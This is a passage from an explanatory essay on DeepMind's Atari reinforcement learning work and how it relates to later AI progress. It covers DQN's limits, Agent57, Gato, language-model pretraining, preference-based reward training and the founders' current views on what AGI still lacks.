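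Montezuma's Revenge ranked last, with DQN scoring zero. Hosu and Rebedea (2016) explained why in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*. To reach the first reward, a key, the player has to go down two ladders, cross the screen over a suspended platform, jump over a monster and climb another ladder. An agent that starts by choosing among 18 actions at random almost never completes this sequence, so it almost never gets a reward to learn from. A person who sees a ladder already knows that only up and down are worth trying.

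### How AGI got into the paper

"Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning" (2013) presents a way to combine deep learning with reinforcement learning. Its stated goal is "a single neural network agent" that can learn as many Atari games as possible, and it makes no claim about AGI. Neither Hassabis nor Legg is among its seven authors.

Hassabis and Legg are both among the 2015 paper's 19 authors. The paper came out a year after Google bought DeepMind. Its account of the work begins with the aim of creating "a single algorithm" that can develop a wide range of competencies, which it calls "a central goal of general artificial intelligence". It cites Legg and Hutter's 2007 paper on universal intelligence for that goal. According to the note on contributions, both founders helped conceive and manage the project, and Hassabis, but not Legg, helped write the paper.

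This wording describes DQN as progress toward a goal of AGI research, not as a generally intelligent system. Kumaran and Hassabis went further when they described the work to the public, calling it "the first demonstration of a general purpose learning agent". They suggested that the technology might one day let people ask Google to plan a backpacking trip through Europe. The experiments didn't involve language or trip planning, so this was a hope about the method rather than an inference from the scores.

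### One network for each game

The change from "a single neural network agent" to "a single algorithm" made the wording more accurate. According to the Methods section of the Nature paper, "a different network was trained on each game", so the 49 results came from 49 networks. The network that had mastered Breakout couldn't play Pong, and its training wasn't used to train the Pong network.

Whether learning each game from scratch counts against DQN depends on which of Legg's standards one applies. In the 2007 formula, an agent meets each environment with no memory of the others, so starting from scratch 49 times is allowed. However, the formula counts the rewards an agent misses while it is learning, and the Atari scores don't. Legg's more demanding 2011 milestone required an agent to learn a wide range of games from raw perceptual input, which DQN did, and to transfer understanding from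 one game to another, which the experiments didn't test.

The scores support the claim that one learning method can produce many different specialists, which was a new and important result in 2015. Concluding that the method could lead to general intelligence requires a further assumption, either that a method good at making specialists can also make a generalist or that more work of the same kind would lead to one.

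### The objection from hours of practice

Josh Tenenbaum, the cognitive scientist whose disagreement Carl Shulman had raised with Legg in 2009, later helped write the best-known criticism of DQN, *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016). The paper examined how much practice DQN needed. DQN played each game for about 924 hours, or 38 days, while the professional player practiced for two hours. It also trained on each stored frame about eight times.

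Their main example was Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. After 924 hours of play, DQN's score was less than 10% of the professional's. Improved versions had reached 83% and 96% by 2016, but they still learned slowly. The version that reached 83% was below 3.5% after two hours, compared with about 1.5% for random play, and it was at 19% after 116 hours and 46% after 231 hours.

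Tenenbaum and his co-author Tomer Ullman tried the game themselves. Each watched about two minutes of expert play on YouTube. Within 20 minutes of practice they reached 6,710 and 7,810 points, while the professional averaged 4,335. This was an informal test with two players, and it compared individual sessions with another person's average. Still, better controls would not eliminate the difference between minutes of human practice and the agent's hundreds of hours of training.

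A reviewer objected that people and DQN were solving different tasks, since people arrive with years of experience and DQN starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point. People learn Frostbite quickly because they already know about objects, falling into water and other creatures' intentions, and a machine that learns like a person needs some equivalent. Their reply weakens the comparison of 924 hours with two as a measure of learning speed. But it also undermines the case for DQN as a step toward AGI, because DQN could not carry knowledge from one game to the next.

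"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" also lists other goals a Frostbite player could be given, such as finishing as close as possible to 300 points, beating a friend by a narrow margin or dying as fast as possible. A person can switch to any of these immediately, while DQN would need retraining.

DeepMind replied in Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues' *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves* (2017), whose 19 authors included Legg and Hassabis. They agreed that humanlike intelligence needs rich internal models and prior knowledge, but wanted machines to learn these with as little hand-engineering as possible. Scientists might be able to write down a theory of physics for a machine, they argued, but they doubted anyone would do the same for Japanese cuisine or ice skating. They also pointed out that newer techniques had already considerably reduced the practice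 DQN needed.

This is a good argument about how machines should get their knowledge, but a weak defence of DQN, which had neither learned this knowledge nor had it built in. Lake and colleagues had also said they were agnostic about whether the knowledge should be learned or built in, so the two sides were closer than the titles of their papers suggest.

### Beating the human score on every game

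DeepMind later built Agent57, which Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) described as the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the standard human score on all 57 games in an enlarged Atari set. According to Google DeepMind (2020), earlier agents had consistently failed on four of these games: Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Solaris and Skiing.

Agent57 gives itself a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, so it has something to learn from before it gets its first reward from the game. It trains 32 variants of its strategy, from very exploratory ones to ones that only maximize points, and a separate controller learns which works best in each game. Skiing needed a variant that gives heavy weight to distant rewards, because the game applies the penalty for missed gates only at the end of the run.

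The result showed that deep reinforcement learning could learn these games, but left open whether it could do so with less practice. Agent57 passed the human score on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but took 78 billion to pass it on the last, Skiing. At 60 frames a second, that is about 41 years of play. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues named data efficiency as an obvious next problem, and noted that all agents at the time were far from the best possible score on some games.

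*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) introduced MEME, an agent that passed the human score on every game after about 75 days of play, 200 times less experience than Agent57 needed. In Alien, where the human baseline is about 7,130 points, Agent57 scored 3,094 after a billion frames and MEME scored 41,049 after 200 million.

Other researchers gave their agents no more practice than the professional had. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) explains that the Atari 100k benchmark allows 100,000 actions, or 1.85 hours of play, on each of 26 games. BBF, a 2023 agent that estimates the value of actions as DQN does, achieved "super-human performance" on the benchmark, according to the paper's abstract on Mila's page for Johan Samir Obando Ceron, a co-author. This result is a strong reply to the numbers in the 2016 objection.

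That claim is about the benchmark as a whole, however, and an average can again hide low scores on individual games. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (November 2026) combines BBF with an ensemble method and improves its scores on Alien and Amidar, to 1,204.5 against a human's 7,128 on Alien and 291.9 against 1,720 on Amidar. The normalised scores are 15% and 16%, so with the same practice time as a person, the agent still plays both games far worse.

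### Newer tests of generality

Agents' scores have continued to rise. *Hadamax Encoding* (Kooi, Yang and Francois-Lavet, 2025) reported the best result on the 57 games for an agent that doesn't learn a model of the game. The improvement came mostly from redesigning the part of the network that processes the picture. Recent work on what the agents have learned is more relevant to the founders' case.

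Lake and colleagues had predicted that changing the colours or objects in a game would wreck DQN's play. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested agents on simplified versions of the games. People cope well with such simplifications, but the agents' scores dropped sharply across several algorithms and network designs, which suggests that they had relied on shortcuts specific to the original versions.

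Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Atari*, found similar fragility outside the simulator. Their team, which includes the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton and the game programmer John Carmack, built a robot that watches a real screen through a camera and moves a real joystick. The robot can learn games, but it played significantly worse when conditions differed slightly from those in which it had learned.

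The claim about a single algorithm has held up much better. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025) describes Dreamer, which learns a model of its surroundings and uses the same settings on more than 150 tasks in eight domains, including the game Minecraft. Dreamer matched or beat specialised methods across those domains. The 2015 sentence about "a wide range of competencies" fits Dreamer rather well, even if it seemed a stretch for 49 Atari games.

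DeepMind has since automated part of the search for such algorithms. In *disco rl*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) had a population of agents play the 57 Atari games while a second network learned the rule the agents used to update themselves. New agents using this rule did well in environments that were not used to discover it, including the dungeon game NetHack. Discovering the rule took about 600 million steps per Atari game, or 34 billion in all, according to *GREMLIN* (2026), which tries a version of the same idea that uses fewer resources.

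Of the later Atari work discussed here, this comes closest to the missing half of Legg's milestone, because a rule for learning that was itself learned from one set of games helps with others. The rule doesn't include an understanding of ladders, keys or monsters, so an agent that uses it still has to work those out again in each new game.

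## Whether later progress followed the founders' route

AlphaGo, DeepMind's most famous success after Atari, added search to deep reinforcement learning. The Go program tried out possible continuations of a game before choosing each move. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. Plaat (2026) recalls in *Learning to Play* that experts had thought such a win was at least ten years away.

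AlphaGo first learned to predict human experts' moves from about 30 million positions, and only then learned from reward by playing against itself. Its successor AlphaZero (2017) learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone, without human games. AlphaZero's search usually finds a better move than its network does alone. The network then trains to imitate the search and to predict the winner, which improves the next search.

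AlphaZero is the purest success of the founders' approach, but it worked under unusually good conditions. The rules gave it a perfect simulator, and every game ended with a clear result. Like DQN, it needed a separate network for each game.

### Gato put hundreds of tasks into one network

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes Gato, a single DeepMind network with 1.2 billion parameters that learned 604 control tasks, as well as image captioning and basic conversation. The researchers converted text, images, button presses and robot arm movements into one kind of sequence, and trained the network to predict the next text or action.

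Gato's training was entirely supervised, so it never learned by trial and error. It combined the skills of many specialist agents by imitating recordings of them, and most of those agents had learned through reinforcement learning. The team found it effective to keep only episodes that scored at least 80% as well as the specialist. In the control tests, Gato also received a successful demonstration of the task by default before attempting it.

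Gato scored more than halfway between random play and the specialist on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. It matched or beat the average human on 23 Atari games. A network of the same size trained only on Atari did so on 44, so training on the other tasks seems to have hurt Gato's Atari play, by taking up network capacity, more than it helped. Reed and colleagues thought a bigger network might fix this, but they had kept Gato small enough to control a robot in real time.

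They also tested transfer directly, by withholding four tasks and then training a smaller version of Gato on a few demonstrations of each:

- Earlier training on all the other data helped most with swinging up a pole on a cart and with a simulated assembly task.
- In a 3D apple-collecting game, practice in similar 3D environments was already enough to approach the maximum score. Training on images and text alone helped too.
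- In Atari's Boxing, earlier training didn't help at all, and a network starting from random weights seemed to do better.

Reed and colleagues suggested that Boxing looks too different from the rest of the data. But Boxing was the only one of the four tasks that tested transfer to a new Atari game, the part of Legg's 2011 milestone that the DQN work had not tested.

Gato did better in a test on a real robot. Its training data included robots stacking red blocks on blue ones. After further training on 500 demonstrations of stacking blue blocks on green ones, it succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a system trained on those demonstrations alone. Skills did transfer, but most clearly between similar tasks.

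### Language models got their breadth from text

The systems that people now call general grew out of language models, which the founders had not emphasized. In pretraining, a language model reads a huge amount of text and predicts each next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss on each token is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to the actual next token. The loss is 1 bit when p is 1/2 and 4 bits when p is 1/16. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss.

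Nobody has to list the tasks a language model should learn, because text already contains translations, worked sums, arguments and computer programs. A model that predicts such text well has to learn some of the skills used to write it. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" (2020), by Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI, showed that their model GPT-3 could attempt a new task from a few examples in its input, with no further training. It could do this across a far wider range of tasks than any Atari agent had handled. In arithmetic, it got every two-digit addition right and about 80% of three-digit ones.

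DeepMind published its first large language model, Gopher, a year and a half later. Researchers at Google had invented the transformer, the design behind these models. When Google merged its AI groups, Google DeepMind (2023) credited them with much of the industry's foundations, "from Deep Reinforcement Learning to Transformers". That is fair to both groups, but DeepMind's founders had built their case on deep reinforcement learning.

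### Reinforcement learning came back as a later stage

A pretrained model continues text, which is different from doing what a user wants. The method that helped close this gap has a direct link to Legg and to Atari. In "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues, including Legg, trained agents without giving them a score. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the better one. A second network learned to assign rewards that would explain their choices:

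P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) ÷ (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards the network assigns to clips A and B. If they are 2 and 1, the predicted chance that a person chooses A is about 73%. The agent then learns from the predicted rewards by ordinary reinforcement learning.

The tests included the seven Atari games from DeepMind's 2013 paper, with about 5,500 human comparisons per game. Results were mixed. The agent failed to clear the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of the game are hard to judge. In the racing game Enduro, it did better than an agent that learned from the real score, because people gave credit for progress toward overtaking other cars.

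OpenAI applied the same idea to language models. In "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues reported that people preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Tuning the largest version took less than 2% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3. At this stage, training with reward mostly steered abilities the model already had.

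In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used reward for something more ambitious. Its R1-Zero model started from a pretrained model and practised on problems whose answers a program could check. For each problem the model wrote a group of answers, and training compared each one with the rest:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right, with a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so a right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and a wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right answers more likely. (If all 16 are wrong, there is nothing to learn from, much as in Montezuma's Revenge. Pretraining matters here because it makes early success possible.)

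On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems for strong American school students, R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek's finished model, R1, which also had supervised training, scored 79.8%. The company's earlier chat model, built from the same pretrained base, scored 39.2%. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, R1's lead over the chat model was much smaller, at 90.8% to 88.5%. MMLU left less room to improve, but the contrast also suggests that training with rewards helps most where answers are easy to check.

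The balance has since shifted further. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that over the previous year the later stages of training, which often include artificial reinforcement learning tasks, had started to match and overtake pretraining in the computing power they use. Legg and Hutter are both co-authors.

### Does reward training add new abilities?

A model may score higher after reinforcement learning because it has learned something new or because it has become more reliable at what it could already do. Yang Yue and colleagues tested these explanations in "Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" (2025). They gave each model a set number of attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems when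 given one attempt, but the pretrained models they had started from overtook them when given many.

A made-up case with two problems shows how this can happen. The pretrained model solves one problem 20% of the time and the other 2% of the time. After reward training, it solves the first 90% of the time and the second never, so its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 11% to 45%. But the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance of success on each try. With 200 tries, the pretrained model has a 98% chance of solving the harder problem, so it would very likely solve both, while the trained model would still solve only the first.

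There are two good replies. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) objected that a model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning, a real risk on AIME, where every answer is a whole number below 1,000. When they required the reasoning to be correct as well, the trained models kept their advantage. In "ProRL", Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) trained a small model for much longer than usual and found puzzles that it could solve but that its pretrained version never did, however many attempts the pretrained version got.

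Yue and colleagues were probably right about the reward training they tested, but that doesn't show that all reward training has the same limit. AI has since gone well beyond school competitions. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve, with a computer-checked proof, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in "The Exponential Time Refutation" (2026). Genewein and colleagues list another AI proof from that year, which showed that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time. No model could have copied these proofs from its pretraining data, but they don't settle the dispute because they don't show how much came from reward training and how much from pretraining and long searches.

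### The case that Legg's design won

In 2009, Legg expected a generative model of the world to do the work of the cortex, alongside a system that learned from reward. Pretraining a model and then training it with rewards looks a lot like that combination.

Legg made a version of this argument in his 2023 interview with Patel, which Cognitive Revolution rebroadcast as *2028 AGI, New Architectures, and Aligning Superhuman Models with Shane Legg*. Patel pointed out that Legg had suggested in his thesis, almost as a side note, measuring intelligence by how well a machine fills in missing words. Legg replied that events had been "very aligned" with the thesis. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, contains an ideal predictor that uses every computable explanation of its observations and gives shorter ones more weight. Adding search and a reward signal turns the predictor into an agent. Legg saw language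 models as very good predictors, so he thought much of the problem was already solved.

Genewein and colleagues argue that good prediction is equivalent to good compression, since a token assigned probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits to store. They therefore treat pretraining on internet-scale data as a limited approximation of AIXI's predictor that improves with scale. They also cite work suggesting that the predictor could in principle do most of what AIXI does.

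This is a very good description of the progress, better than most people managed in 2009, but a much weaker account of what caused it. Genewein and colleagues concede that "modern AI developments are not mainly driven by Universal AI theory". Legg thought the brain's reward system was essentially temporal-difference learning, which DQN used. DeepSeek's method instead compares each finished answer with the others in its group. DeepMind also spent its early years mainly on the reward half, while others built the predictor that made the combination work.

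### The case that generality came from human text

In a 2016 lecture, Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, said that if intelligence is a cake, unsupervised learning is the bulk of it, supervised learning is the icing and reinforcement learning is the cherry. He later replaced "unsupervised" with "self-supervised", which means learning to predict parts of the data from other parts, as language models do.

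He argued that reward provides little information, because it is a single number that may arrive only occasionally. A language model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and then learns only whether the answer was right gets at most one bit from the whole attempt. In pretraining, it gets a correction at every token. GPT-3 could also do a wide range of tasks before anyone tuned it with reward, while seven years of Atari agents had produced nothing comparable. On this view, the Atari work was not on the main route to later progress.

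The order of events supports LeCun. However, a few bits of information can help a lot if they concern the right thing, as R1-Zero's jump on AIME shows. Christiano, Legg and their colleagues also used Atari to test the preference method that OpenAI later applied to language models, so work on games did contribute to later progress. LeCun himself has long argued that models which only predict text won't reach human-level intelligence, and that machines need to learn from richer data such as video.

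In 2023, Legg told Patel that language models were "mimicking the data", and that real creativity requires searching for possibilities nobody has tried. His example was move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee. AlphaGo's network estimated about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play that move, but its search found that the move was strong.

### The case for learning from experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, thinks reward should be used for more than the final stage of training. In "Reward is enough" (2021), he, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued that maximising reward in a rich environment could be enough to produce intelligence and all the abilities that go with it. A squirrel that tries to get as much food as possible needs to see, climb, remember where it buried its nuts and keep other squirrels away from them. These abilities all serve the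 same goal, so nobody has to specify them separately.

Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in "Scalar reward is not enough" (2021). They accepted learning from reward but objected to combining everything an agent should pursue into one number. Suppose three plans score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on speed and safety. With any fixed weights that add up to 1, one of the lopsided plans scores at least 5 and the balanced plan scores only 4, so the agent never chooses the balanced plan. A designer who anticipates this can reward the lower of the two scores instead. But if priorities change after training, an agent that has learned only a single number may have to start again, whereas one that tracks both scores can adjust.

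That objection is sound, but it doesn't address the larger difficulty. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the squirrel. Even if reward is enough in principle, it is largely unclear how much experience an engineer would need, and pretraining is so useful because it skips most of that experience.

Silver and Sutton accepted in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025) that human data had given AI broad abilities, but argued that it was running out as a source of progress in fields like mathematics and science, and couldn't take machines beyond what people already know. Their main example was AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for formal mathematics that started from about 100,000 human proofs and then generated around 100 million more through reinforcement learning. They wanted future agents to learn over months or years from measurable results, such as heart rate and sleep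 for a user with a fitness goal, or exam scores for someone learning a language.

Mathematics is the easiest case, though, because a computer can check a proof quickly. A fitness plan takes months to work, and a better heart rate may have other causes. Genewein and colleagues list the speed of the physical world among the fundamental limits on even superintelligent machines, because such machines can't speed up experiments that nobody can simulate well enough. But they also think agents' own experience, in simulation and in the real world, may make up for a shortage of good text. The growing share of computing that goes to later training suggests Silver and Sutton were right about the direction, although all of that training still builds on a model that first learned from people.

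### What the founders think is missing

Neither founder now argues that reward and scale are enough. On Google DeepMind's podcast in December 2025, Hassabis said the company put about half its effort into scaling and half into new ideas, and that he expected AGI to need both. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he named three gaps: learning continually after training, planning coherently over long periods, and consistency. He said a system that wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad can still get elementary maths wrong if someone words the question a certain way.

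He and Legg also publish their ideas through the DeepMind Institute, which opened on 16 September 2026 with Legg as managing editor. Its directors concede that AI still lacks consistency and creativity, according to *Google DeepMind lance Institut DeepMind, un groupe de réflexion* (2026). The institute describes its essays as conversation starters that reflect each author's ideas, so they are a less direct guide to the founders' views than the founders' own interviews. Some describe systems very different from the single reward-seeking agent in Legg and Hutter's formula. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026), for example, suggests that AGI may arrive as societies of agents that can do more together than any one model.

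In his most detailed recent statement, the paper with Genewein, Legg reports a fairly broad consensus that today's approach won't reach human-level AGI without additions. The missing parts include much longer working memory, continual learning and reliable decisions in interactive environments. The last of these is roughly what the Atari work was meant to address.

The memory problem also goes back to the founders' early interests. Legg told Patel in 2023 that language models' input resembled working memory and their slowly trained weights resembled the cortex, but that they had nothing like the hippocampus, which lets a person hear a name once and remember it the next day. He expected that fixing this would take a new architecture as well as scale, though he saw no "big walls" in the way. DeepMind had borrowed the idea of replay from the hippocampus for DQN, but not the ability to learn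 from a single event.

Genewein and colleagues regard such additions as an evolution of the current approach. They reserve "paradigm shift" for more drastic changes, such as pretraining based on reinforcement learning, which would again use reward from the start of training.
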